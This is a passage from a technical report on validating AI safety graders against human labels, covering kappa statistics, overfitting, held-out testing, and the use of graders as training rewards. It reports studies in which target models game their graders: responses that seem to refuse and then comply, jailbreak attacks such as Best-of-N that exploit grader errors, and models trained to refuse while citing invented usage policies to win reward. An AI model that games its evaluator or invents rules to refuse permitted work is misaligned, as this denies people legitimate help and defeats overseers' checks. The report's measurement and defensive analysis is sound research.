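| 10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The gains shrink with each further attempt, so the chart would appear to level off, much as if the grader were converging at 0.72. Plotting every version's score, including the failures, makes the illusion easier to spot because the scores would scatter around 0.60 with no trend.

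Assuming independent errors is pessimistic when all the versions label the same development set, because a response that is difficult for one version tends to be difficult for the others, which makes their errors correlated. If the correlation were 0.75, the part of the error that differs between versions would be half as large, and the highest-scoring version would score about 0.66. But automatic optimisers can try far more than 20 prompts. With 200 versions and independent errors, the highest score would be expected to reach 0.78, which may help to explain the overfitting that Dev and colleagues observed.

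Revising the grader to fix particular disagreements adds another bias. A patch about insulin pens improves the score on the responses that prompted it even if it does nothing elsewhere. Neither the calculation above nor a confidence interval calculated from the development set accounts for this bias.

The held-out set removes both biases if the developer uses it only once. In the 20-version example, the winner would have an expected kappa of 0.60 on held-out responses, and the apparent gain of 0.12 would disappear. If the developer reads the held-out disagreements, revises the grader and runs it on the same set again, the set becomes development data, and a second confirmation requires fresh labels. Fresh labels are expensive, so it makes sense to label enough responses for two or three held-out sets at the start and keep the later ones sealed.

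### A combined rule

The four rules fail in different ways, which makes it possible to combine their useful parts. A developer can treat a grader as converged when all of the following are true:

- The lower end of kappa's 95% confidence interval is above a level chosen before testing began.
- The gains from recent revisions are within sampling error, and the labelled set is large enough to have detected a gain worth having.
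- Sensitivity and the false-positive rate both meet limits chosen in advance, again using the unfavourable end of each interval.

Only the development set can be used to test the second condition, because that condition compares several versions. From version 4 to version 6, kappa rose by 0.008. Suppose 21 labels changed, 12 for the better and 9 for the worse. The paired interval for the gain then runs from about −0.02 to +0.03. If the developer had decided that a gain of less than 0.05 wouldn't justify another round of work, this interval would be good evidence of a plateau. An interval from −0.10 to +0.12 would also contain zero, but it would only show that the set was too small.

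The other two conditions apply to the held-out set. Suppose version 6 correctly flags 170 of the set's 200 violations and wrongly flags 45 of its 1,800 safe responses.

| Measure | Limit chosen in advance | Held-out estimate | Unfavourable end of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | At least 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity | At least 75% | 85% | 79% |
| False-positive rate | At most 4% | 2.5% | 3.3% |

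This version passes. Its kappa is slightly lower than the 0.83 it had on the development set, as expected after five rounds of revision. The result depends on having plenty of violations in the held-out set. With only 50, a grader that caught 43 (86%) would have a lower confidence bound on sensitivity of about 74% and would fail the sensitivity limit.

Kappa can't replace the error limits for each class. On this set, a grader that catches 140 of the 200 violations with no false alarms has a kappa of 0.81, as does one that catches 190 with 66 false alarms. Anthropic's guidance on wellbeing evaluations treats both harm and excessive refusal as failures of the target model. A grader for such an evaluation needs an error limit for each kind of failure, since an average error rate could hide poor grading of one kind.

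The numbers in the table are illustrative. Published guidance offers little help in choosing them, and Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations doesn't name a coefficient for comparing graders with people. The human ceiling helps show whether the limits are realistic. If reviewers reach a kappa of only 0.60 with each other, a developer who required 0.80 from a grader would probably end up fitting it to one reviewer's habits.

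A grader may stop improving before it reaches the limits. Rewriting the same prompt again is then unlikely to help. The developer has to change something larger, such as the underlying model or the amount of context it receives, or narrow the grader's job and send the difficult category to people. Lowering the limits after seeing the result would defeat the purpose of choosing them in advance.

### Changing the references after a failed test

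Roy's study shows how hard it is to follow a preset rule to the end. Before using the grader on 1,413 model responses, Roy required it to meet three thresholds: a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.80 on the required pieces of information, at least 90% exact agreement on the critical ones, and 100% agreement on safety checks, which mostly concerned whether an answer made a materially false claim.

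On 30 test responses, the grader easily met the first two thresholds but matched the reference labels on only 25 of 30 safety checks. A reviewer examined the seven disputed judgements and agreed with the reference label each time. The errors came from gaps in the grader's instructions, which, for example, didn't define when a false claim was "material". Up to this point, Roy followed the revision process as intended. He rewrote the instructions, left the thresholds and scoring criteria unchanged, and froze the new version before building a held-out set.

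The revised grader then matched 95 of 99 safety checks on the held-out set, which again fell short of 100%. Counting the other criteria, the grader disagreed with the reference scores on eight responses. A reviewer rescored those eight without seeing the grader's verdicts. They were mixed in random order with twelve decoys, on which the reviewer and the grader had agreed. The reviewer changed none of the decoy scores but changed six of the eight disputed ones, all towards the grader's. With those changes, the grader matched all 99 safety checks and passed.

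Roy reports both results and describes 95 of 99 as the untouched result. The blind procedure is also much better than asking reviewers whether the grader was right. Even so, rescoring only the disagreements can raise agreement but never lower it. In the first section's table of 1,000 responses, the human and the grader disagreed on 40, and kappa was 0.58. If reviewers re-examined those 40 and sided with the grader on half of the misses and half of the false alarms, kappa would rise to 0.79 without any change to the grader.

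Errors that the grader and the human share would stay hidden. Suppose both had missed about nine violations, or 1% of the 930 responses they had both passed. Sensitivity would appear to be 80% after the rescoring, but the true figure would be 68%. Decoys help only if the reviewer notices the mistake the second time. None of the 62 scored items in Roy's decoys changed, which is strong evidence that the reviewer was consistent, but a reviewer who misunderstands a criterion can make the same mistake both times.

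A later check suggests that the grader's 96% agreement on the untouched held-out set was closer to the truth than the 100% after the rescoring. When a reviewer rated 60 of the study's actual responses, the grader agreed on 93% of the main safety checks. Only one person did the rating, and the sample may have been harder than average because a quarter of it consisted of responses in which the grader had found a critical shortcoming. Roy classed two of the four disagreements as clear grader errors.

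Reference labels are sometimes wrong, and known errors should be corrected. A fair correction would have reviewers rescore the disagreements and a random sample of agreements, without knowing which items are which, and would estimate from the sampled agreements how many shared errors remain. The developer should report agreement before and after the correction. If a release or a large study depends on the grader, a new held-out set is better, because its labels can't have been changed in response to the grader's answers.

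Roy's 100% threshold was also a poor fit for a test of this size. A grader with 98% true agreement would have only about a 14% chance of matching all 99 checks, and one that did could still disagree on about 3% of future checks. A threshold on the lower confidence bound, such as at least 95% agreement, would have been more realistic and depended less on four disputed labels.

### Testing the grader that will run

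A validation result applies only to the configuration tested: the model version, the full prompt, the settings, and any rule for combining repeated runs. The 0.85 correlation for HelpBench came from Gemini 2.5 Pro at a temperature of 0, and Roy used a date-stamped version of GPT-5.4 at a fixed level of reasoning effort. If a developer later switches to a cheaper model but keeps the same rubric, the earlier kappa provides very little evidence about the new grader.

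Liao and colleagues (2026) found that graders are more lenient when a rule is part of a larger ruleset. Developers often refine rules one at a time because the disagreements are easier to read, then combine the rules into a long policy. The finding suggests that a grader given the full policy would miss violations it detected when given a single rule. The held-out test therefore has to use the complete policy, even if most of the revision used single rules.

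Testing a grader on short, isolated responses doesn't validate it for reading 50-page transcripts, or for use with software that cuts off the end of a long conversation. Small technical changes can also alter the verdicts. For example, Tamba found that an evaluation tool had left its grader's temperature at the provider's default.

After any change to the grader, the developer can run the old and new configurations on the development set and compare the labels. Running the old configuration twice shows how many labels change without any revision. If the new configuration changes clearly more labels than that, or changes them mostly in one direction, the grader needs another held-out test before anyone relies on its earlier kappa.

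## How well safety graders agree with people, and where the agreement breaks down

Published kappas between graders and human reviewers range from about 0 to above 0.9. Some of this variation reflects how good the graders are, but much of it comes from the question the graders had to answer, the responses researchers chose for the test, and how the researchers calculated agreement. A grader that agrees well with people on one set of responses may not agree as well on another. Well-known safety graders have performed close to chance on responses produced by adversarial attacks, and many graders change their verdict when a response opens with an apology.

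### Why raw agreement and kappa can be far apart

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models as graders and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used three benchmarks, in which the grader chooses the better of two responses. The benchmarks mainly measure general quality, although RewardBench includes a safety category. MT-Bench has 2,391 pairs labelled with expert preferences, JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs with a known better response.

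On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below raw agreement for every grader. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, although it matched the experts on 84.9% of pairs. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

Chance agreement can't explain most of the gap on MT-Bench, though Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. The benchmark has three labels (the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie), which the paper describes as balanced. Chance agreement would then be about a third, so 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, only seven points lower.

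Ties probably account for much of the rest. The raw figure leaves out every pair that the experts called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. Suppose a fifth of the pairs are ties and the grader never answers "tie". If it matches the experts on 85% of the other pairs, it matches them on 68% of all pairs. Chance agreement is 40%, so kappa is 0.47, close to the published values. A safety team would create the same misleading gap between the two figures if it dropped "unclear" responses from raw agreement but kept them in kappa.

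RewardBench has only two labels, and Norman and colleagues randomised the order of the responses so that both labels were equally common. Claude Opus 4.6 had 94.3% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.88, which is about the gap expected when chance agreement is 50%. Without the randomisation, the benchmark's usual software would have put the better response first every time, and every grader's kappa would have been 0.

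The graders' rankings also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B was 5th of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The MT-Bench ranking is fragile because all 21 kappas lie between 0.38 and 0.51. Llama's kappa was only 0.03 higher than 15th-placed Claude Haiku 4.5's, which is about the margin of error for one kappa on a set of this size. On JudgeBench, Haiku was far ahead, with 0.65 to Llama's 0.28. Matching people's preferences and recognising correct answers are different skills, so neither ranking is a good guide to which model would make the best safety grader.

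The paper recommends five checks before anyone deploys a grader:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha alongside raw agreement, and treat the corrected figure as the main one.
2. Show each pair in both orders and measure how far the grader favours one position.
3. Run the grader at least three times at temperature 0, with cached answers turned off.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
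5. If its agreement with itself exceeds 0.95, confirm that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

Most safety graders read one response at a time, so they can't show position bias. The second check can be adapted for them by changing something irrelevant about the response, such as its formatting or tone, and seeing whether the verdict changes. The fourth check also needs adapting, since two public benchmarks may both differ from the responses the grader will see in use. A sample of those responses, labelled by people, would be more informative than a second benchmark.

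### Results on safety tasks

Safety studies usually have far fewer human labels. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested graders on chatbots' answers to people with symptoms of psychosis. They rewrote 16 clinical case descriptions as first-person messages and collected a response to each from four models. Two people labelled the 64 responses on seven yes/no criteria, such as whether a response validated the user's delusion or failed to suggest professional help.

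*RAG-Safety-Bench* includes human checks of two graders, each on 100 examples. One grader decided whether a response conveyed the harmful information the user asked for, and the other decided why a model refused. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* checked a grader that labelled responses to harmful requests in English and Hausa as safe or unsafe.

| Study and question | Human-labelled sample | Grader–human kappa | Human–human kappa |
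|---|---|---|---|
| Reese and colleagues: seven psychosis criteria | 64 responses, 448 labels | 0.56 to 0.75 | 0.80 |
| *RAG-Safety-Bench*: was the harmful answer conveyed? | 100 examples | 0.90 to 0.92 | 0.94 |
| *RAG-Safety-Bench*: why did the model refuse? | 100 examples | 0.71 to 0.73 | 0.86 |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*: safe or unsafe? | 270 responses | About 0.69 (calculated from its error counts) | 0.69 (as reported) |

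The highest kappas in the table, 0.90 and 0.92, are for a grader that compared each response with a summary of the harmful answer and decided whether the response contained it. This task did not require a judgement about safety. The grader agreed with one annotator on 95% of examples and with the other on 96%, and the sample included responses with and without the harmful answer. These agreement rates give exactly the reported kappas when the labels are evenly split.

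The benchmark's harm rates come from different graders: LlamaGuard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma. A response counts as unsafe when at least two of them flag it, and the paper reports no human check of those labels. ShieldGemma flagged only 0.2% of responses about fraud and scams, compared with about 15% for each of the others. This is probably a difference in policy, because ShieldGemma was run with four policies (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material), none of which clearly covers fraud. For fraud, the two-of-three vote therefore requires LlamaGuard and WildGuard to agree, which makes misses more likely. The team would see this if it calculated sensitivity for each category against human labels. An overall kappa might not show it, because fraud is only one of 20 subcategories.

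A fault in the instructions also explains many of the errors about refusals. In almost all the mismatches, the annotators thought that the model hadn't refused. Some responses began by saying that the documents lacked the answer and then gave useful information anyway. But the grader's instructions offered only three labels: a refusal for safety reasons, a refusal for lack of information, or "other". There was no label for "not a refusal", so rewriting the definitions of the existing labels would have done little to fix these errors. Kappa indicated that there was a problem, but people had to read the mismatches to find the cause.

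### One kappa for several criteria

The models that graded responses to psychosis agreed with the human consensus much more on some criteria than on others. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall kappa, 0.75, followed by Qwen at 0.68 and Kimi K2 at 0.56. For individual criteria, kappas ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Gemini matched the consensus perfectly on whether a response failed to suggest professional help, which is usually clear from the text. A majority vote of the three graders had a kappa of only 0.34 on whether a response encouraged or embellished a delusion.

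That second criterion covers some of the most worrying responses. When a user described hostile forces trying to take away their powers, Llama 3.1 suggested creating a protective barrier, "physical or metaphysical". A developer who saw only the overall kappa of 0.75 might trust the grader to catch responses like this.

Combining criteria can also inflate kappa. Suppose that 90% of responses violate one criterion and 10% violate another, and that a grader flags responses at random at those same rates. Its kappa is 0 on each criterion. When the two criteria are combined, it matches 82% of the labels, while chance agreement is only 50%, so its kappa rises to 0.64. The combined kappa is higher because the grader flags each criterion as often as people do, even though its flags don't identify which responses violate either one. The same effect may have raised the overall figures in this study,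 including the 0.80 between the two people.

The figures for single criteria are imprecise because each rests on only 64 responses. A kappa of 0.34 would have a margin of error of at least 0.2, and probably more because the responses come from only 16 messages. Even with a perfect match on all 64 responses, the true mismatch rate could be almost 5%. The two reviewers had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so Reese and colleagues suggest that trained raters might improve the labels.

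They also used yes/no criteria for a single condition because an earlier study, which used a 10-point scale and broad criteria, had found very little agreement between graders and people on mental-health responses. The comparison supports using narrow questions, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

Agreement also varies by criterion for coding agents. Do and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for whether an agent had read the right files, but between −0.02 and 0.37 for the other four aspects of agents' behaviour. Rare violations partly explain the low values, but the disagreements were also concentrated in runs with exceptionally long logs. The researchers suspect that graders fail to track an agent's cumulative use of resources. New labels would help to test this if the team included enough long runs to calculate agreement for them separately.

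### When the published kappa needs a second look

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a kappa of 0.692, which it describes as agreement between its two human experts. It does not report the grader's own kappa, but readers can estimate it from the figures discussed earlier: 86.7% raw agreement, 26 missed violations, 10 false alarms and 94.4% precision. The grader must have correctly flagged about 169 violations, which gives a kappa of about 0.69.

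The similarity to the reported figure is suspicious. If the grader correctly flagged 167 violations, precision would still round to 94.4%, and its kappa with the human labels would be exactly 0.692. The paper may have mislabeled the kappa between the grader and the humans as the kappa between the experts. If so, it doesn't report how well the experts agree with each other, and readers can't tell whether the grader's 0.69 is close to that level or far below it.

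The grader's confidence scores do not indicate when it is wrong. Its mean confidence score was 0.99, but it disagreed with the human labels on 13% of responses. The paper treats this confidence as evidence that the grader is well aligned with its rubric, but a grader can be very confident even when it misreads the rubric.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 medical studies that used language models as graders. The kappas it compared from ten of these studies ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. This shows that graders can agree well with experts on specialised material, but it isn't an estimate for safety graders, because the ten studies include tasks such as checking the quality of medical images and rating longevity advice. Researchers may also be more willing to publish a kappa when it is high.

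The choice of reference can change the result as much as the choice of grader. In one study in the review, a grader's label matched that of at least one expert on 83% of items, but matched the majority of experts on only 51%. The first test is very easy to pass when experts disagree, because almost any label will match at least one of them. In another study, raw agreement was 80% and kappa was 0.59. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to one rating being much more common than the others.

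### Responses shaped by attacks

A grader's kappa describes its performance on responses like those in the test set. If it later grades different kinds of responses, which researchers call a distribution shift, that kappa may no longer apply. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured this for adversarial attacks, which alter a prompt to get past a model's safety training.

The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and used five attack methods on four open-weight models. They ran an automated grader called StrongREJECT on the results and had people label 6,642 responses that it had flagged. The human scale ran from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of the flagged responses as harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless responses the wrong way round, but its counts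 and its description of the scores support this reading.)

Four other graders then labelled a balanced subset of 2,746 of these responses. The paper gives two figures for their average accuracy, 53% and 57%. When exactly half of the human labels are violations, chance agreement is always 50%, so these accuracies correspond to kappas of 0.06 and 0.14. Changing the threshold for a flag would not have helped much. One grader, JailJudge, ranked a harmful response above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

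This near-chance performance may not hold for all responses, because StrongREJECT had already flagged every response in the test, which leaves out the plain refusals that graders find easy. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 1,000 of 10,000 responses, including 220 that are harmful. If a second grader correctly passes the other 9,000 and is right on half of the flagged ones, harmful and harmless alike, its overall accuracy is 95%, but it catches only 110 of the 220 harmful responses and its kappa is 0.28.

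Both figures are correct, but the 95% covers all the output from the attacks, while the 50% covers only the responses that determine whether an attack counts as successful. The 50% is more useful to a researcher who wants to know which attacks work.

Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of harm. The human labelers judged whether the model was trying to comply, so they could label a bomb recipe as harmful even if it wouldn't work. They also counted partial answers with heavy caveats as harmful. LlamaGuard and the other graders use their own policies, which may treat these cases differently. The quality of the human labels is less of a concern, because the researchers reviewed 90 labeling assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels. That would be a kappa of about 0.85 if 22% of the labels were "harmful".

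The graders' accuracy also depended on the target model. When the researchers submitted the harmful requests unaltered, the HarmBench grader's accuracy ranged from 45% on responses from Llama 3.1 8B to 58% on those from Gemma 27B. A developer who validates a grader on one model's output therefore has only weak evidence about how it will perform on another's.

New labels for the new attacks and models would have revealed all of this. A fresh sample from the original validation set would probably have shown the same high agreement as before. The term "held-out" can mislead here, because a held-out set protects against overfitting but usually comes from the same source as the development set.

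### How repeated attempts exploit a good grader

Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, makes small random changes to a prompt and tries again, up to 10,000 times. Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the grader flags any of the responses. Under this rule, if a grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 and its errors are independent, 1,000 harmless responses have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. With 10,000 harmless responses, a false success is almost certain.

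In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the grader's precision, and the lowest afterwards. An attack may therefore appear the most effective just because it gives the grader the most chances to be wrong. But people labelled only flagged responses, so the number of successful attacks the grader, StrongREJECT, missed is unknown, and the corrected rates may be too low.

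A random sample of responses would not have exposed this problem, even with new human labels. A specificity of 99.9% looks excellent, and kappa would also be high if the sample contained many violations. The developer has to check the grader on the decision it will make, here whether an attack succeeded on a given request, by having people read the flagged response that decided each case. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

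The study also found that responses did not become consistently more harmful as the attacks optimised their prompts. One of the attacks uses a grader's score to decide how to change the prompt, so it can improve that score without obtaining anything more dangerous. (Training a target model against a grader creates a similar risk.)

Its other proposals are less convincing. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which the graders were most accurate, which raises their average accuracy to 70%, or a kappa of about 0.4 if the labels are still balanced. The researchers chose those requests using the same accuracy scores they then reported, so some of the gain is probably luck. A team that uses only easy requests will also learn nothing about the harms its grader handles badly. Agreement between graders could not replace human labels either, because the four graders sometimes agreed almost unanimously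 on a wrong answer.

Deliberate changes to the test items can also lower agreement outside adversarial research. In a medical study that Li and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with people when it checked medical concepts in their original form, but 0.24 when it checked altered versions. The researchers could detect this drop only because they had human labels for both versions.

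### Apologies and other surface features

A grader can agree with people for the wrong reasons. Refusals often begin with an apology, so a grader that looks for apologies will usually be right, but it will fail when a model apologises and then answers the harmful request.

*Safer or Luckier?* tested this with 11 graders from 2023 and 2024, using 576 safety-related prompts and 2,303 pairs of responses. In one experiment, each grader compared the safety of a response with that of a copy containing an irrelevant change, such as an opening apology, a fake authoritative source or a closing offer of further help. The correct answer was always a tie.

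The apology had by far the largest effect. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy over the original by 97 percentage points. Most of the other graders also chose the apologetic copy more often, but Command R chose the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

A second experiment was closer to normal use. The researchers compared responses from two different models, making the same change to every response from one of them. Adding an apology shifted that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and changing the order of the two responses shifted it by up to 29. These effects are smaller than in the first experiment because the responses differed in other ways that the graders could use, but they are still large enough to reverse many comparisons between models.

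Length mattered much less. Making responses longer without changing their meaning shifted win rates by less than 2.5 points. Norman and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between length and verdict for their 21 graders on MT-Bench. Verbosity was a common worry about earlier graders, but these results suggest that a safety team should address apologies and disclaimers first.

The graders matched the majority of three human annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs overall, and on less than 60% of pairs about self-harm. Agreement with people was a poor guide to robustness. Larger models generally agreed with people more often than smaller ones from the same family, but they weren't consistently harder to mislead.

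A grader can have a high kappa even if it only checks for an apology. Suppose a labelled set has 500 safe responses and 500 violations. An apology appears in 80% of the safe responses and 5% of the violations, and the grader passes a response only if it contains one. It correctly passes 400 safe responses and flags 475 violations, for 87.5% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.75. Now suppose a new version of the target model apologises in half of its violations. The grader still passes 400 safe responses but flags only 250 violations, and kappa falls to 0.30.

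The developer could have found this failure before the new model existed by adding an apology to the start of known violations and rerunning the grader. This needs no new human labels, because an apology doesn't make dangerous instructions safe. Labeling more of the old model's outputs would have given a kappa of about 0.75 again. Labeling the new model's outputs would have revealed the failure, but later.

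Responses like these also occur without any editing. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* sorted 933 unsafe responses into four groups. In one common group, the responses appeared to refuse and then provided the information. In another, they presented usable instructions as history. According to the paper, the 26 violations that its grader missed were subtle harms that the human experts had noticed.

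Combining graders with opposite biases reduces the effect of surface features. The best panel in *Safer or Luckier?* had three models, which the researchers chose partly because their biases would offset each other. It was much steadier than most single graders but remained sensitive to apologies and the order of the responses. The researchers picked the models using results from the same tests, so the panel's advantage might be smaller on new data. They also suggest asking graders narrower questions, such as whether a response contains misinformation, but they didn't test this.

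### Graders that are consistent but biased

Repeated runs can make a biased grader look reliable. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself more than any other grader they tested for consistency, at 0.992 on MT-Bench. It also had the strongest position bias, at 0.192, so it favoured one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased grader. When the researchers swapped the two responses, it changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs.

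Kappa doesn't reliably expose position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a position bias of 0.125 and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost none, at 0.008, but their kappas on MT-Bench were practically the same, at 0.437 and 0.440. New labels would probably have given the same result, because many kinds of error can produce a kappa of 0.44. Swapping the order of the answers revealed the difference in bias without any labels.

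The measure of position bias compares how often each position wins overall, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 0.020, yet it changed its verdict on 18% of MT-Bench pairs when the order changed. Some changes were probably random variation, since its agreement with itself was among the lowest. Developers should therefore report how often individual verdicts change as well as the overall bias.

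For a safety grader, a bias towards particular target models may matter more. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade three models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and had GPT-4o grade 150 of the same responses as a check. Both graders gave Claude Opus 4.5 a safe rate of 40%, but for Gemini 3 Pro the Gemini grader's rate was 26% and GPT-4o's was 18%. The paper interprets this difference as favouritism towards a related model.

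The evidence is weak, since the difference comes from only 13 safe labels against 9 if the 150 responses were split evenly between the three models. GPT-4o might also be the grader that is wrong. Human labels could settle this, but a single kappa for all three models would not, because a few lenient verdicts on one model would barely affect it. The developer would have to compare the grader's flag rate with the human flag rate for each target model, using enough responses from each to detect a difference of this size.

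General leniency is easier to find and sometimes easy to fix. Li and colleagues describe a grader for medical training exercises that marked students generously until researchers explicitly told it to be stricter. New labels from a strict examiner would have lowered kappa, and the flag rates would have shown that the grader was too lenient. If the labels had come from an equally lenient examiner, kappa would have been high and the leniency would have gone unnoticed.

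## Using the grader's verdicts as training feedback

A developer can also use a grader to train the target model by rewarding the responses the grader passes and penalising those it flags. Mistakes then matter more than they do in an evaluation, where a missed violation only makes the reported rate slightly too low. In training, the target model is rewarded for the missed violation and becomes more likely to produce similar responses. The grader's kappa may therefore be far lower by the end of training than it was before.

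### From a label to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, each response receives a numerical reward, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. One common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each against the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

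Suppose the target model answers a prompt eight times, and the grader passes six responses (reward 1) and flags two (reward 0). Each passed response has an advantage of +0.58, and each flagged one has −1.73. If one of the six is a violation that the grader missed, it also gets +0.58, so training encourages it as strongly as each of the five safe responses.

If all eight responses to a prompt get the same label, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures how often this happens, separately from the grader's accuracy. At 5% prevalence, the earlier grader, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, flags 9.25% of responses, so about 46% of groups of eight would contain no flags even if flags were independent. Just over half of its flags are false alarms, which penalise the target model for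 safe answers.

### Rule Based Rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, published in 2024 by Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, is a detailed early example. It covered four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The policy assigned each kind of request a response type. In a hard refusal, the model briefly apologizes and says it can't help. In a soft refusal, it gives a more tailored response, for example acknowledging a suicidal user's feelings while declining to describe methods. For other requests, the model should comply.

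The method turns this policy into a reward in four steps:

1. A grader checks simple yes/no statements about the response, such as whether it contains an apology, refuses, or criticises the user. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number, φ.
2. Rules rank the possible combinations. When the policy requires a hard refusal, a refusal without judgmental language is ideal, a judgmental refusal is less good, and compliance is unacceptable.
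3. The developer fits a weight, w, for each number, using synthetic responses whose correct ranking follows from the rules. The fitting penalises any pair in which the better response doesn't score at least one point more than the worse one.
4. The weighted sum is added to the score from a reward model, a separate model trained on human comparisons of how helpful responses are.

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

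The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand and tuned the grader's prompts against them. Average accuracy on the statements ranged from 43.8% for the smallest grader to 93.6% for the largest. The tuning used the same responses, so these are development-set results, and they are not corrected for chance agreement.

Researchers on the team then compared three trained models without knowing which was which:

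| Training data or method | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness data and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule Based Rewards avoided most of the excessive refusals that came with the human ratings, but let through some disallowed content. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each error is. Mu and colleagues combined the two measures into an F1 score, which weights them equally. Rule Based Rewards scored highest at 97.1, compared with 95.8 for helpfulness data alone and 91.7 for human ratings.

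"Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety" used the same yes/no statements in its automated evaluation as in the reward, an overlap the paper acknowledges. Results from other graders are somewhat reassuring. On real user conversations, the training grader found no disallowed content in 96.0% of responses from the model trained with Rule Based Rewards, and Llama Guard 2 passed 95.2%. But the training grader's flag rate had fallen further, from 30.7% to 4.0%, compared with 14.3% to 4.8% for Llama Guard 2, so the model may have exploited the training grader slightly. It had little opportunity to do so, because each safety prompt appeared only once in training.

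In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) later tested whether graders that reason before they score are harder to exploit. They treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct and trained smaller graders to imitate it, some with reasoning and some without. On 738 test examples, the reasoning and non-reasoning graders differed much less in Krippendorff's alpha after this training than before it.

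Target models trained against graders without reasoning earned ever higher rewards while their scores from the large model began to fall. With reasoning graders, the large model's scores rose too, but the target models had learned to refuse the request, cite a usage policy they had invented for it, and add an assessment calling the refusal appropriate. This trick also worked on GPT-4.1, though nobody had trained the target models against it. A safety grader that rewards refusals could easily have the same weakness.

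### Why agreement before training does not limit later errors

Training on the grader's verdicts shifts the distribution of the model's outputs away from violations the grader catches and towards those it passes.

Suppose the 0.90/0.95 grader catches 95% of blatant violations but only 20% of disguised ones, such as instructions presented as history. Before training, 467 of the 500 violations in 10,000 responses are blatant. Training then shifts the target model towards disguised violations until only 133 of the 500 are blatant. The grader still catches the same share of each kind, but its overall sensitivity has fallen from 0.90 to 0.40.

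The table compares this outcome with one in which training works and the true violation rate falls to 1%.

| | Before training | Training works | Training exploits the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Violation rate the grader reports | 9.3% | 5.9% | 6.8% |
| Kappa on fresh labels | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Violations among passed responses | 0.6% | 0.1% | 3.2% |

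The reported rate and kappa on fresh labels fall in both cases, but kappa falls further when training works because violations have become rare. A developer who treated a drop in kappa as the warning sign would therefore be more alarmed when training works. The developer can distinguish the two cases by measuring sensitivity and the share of violations among passed responses.

Kappa does say something about the start of training. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, derive an approximation for how a small training step changes the average score that an expert would give. The change is proportional to the covariance between the grader's scores and the expert's among responses to the same prompt. For yes/no labels, covariance is

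π(1 − π)(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where π is prevalence. This is half of p_o − p_e, the numerator of kappa. A positive kappa among responses to the same prompt therefore suggests that the first steps will reduce violations.

The condition about prompts matters because a grader can have a high overall kappa by flagging every answer about weapons and passing every answer about cooking. If it can't distinguish a safe answer about weapons from a dangerous one, it gives all eight responses to a weapons prompt the same reward, which gives training no signal. A developer who plans to train on a grader's verdicts should label several responses to each prompt and check agreement within prompts. Even then, the approximation is too optimistic later in training. Ye and Benton found that it usually predicted improvement while the expert's scores were falling.

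### How far the errors can grow

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems, where the correct answers are known. The graders saw a solution but not the correct answer, and they stayed the same throughout training. At the start, Wang set each grader's threshold so that it passed 80% of correct solutions. The results for the smallest target model, with 0.5 billion parameters, include:

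| Grader | Wrong answers caught, before → after | Test answers accepted, before → after | True test accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 53% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 74% → 14% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 55% → 1% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |

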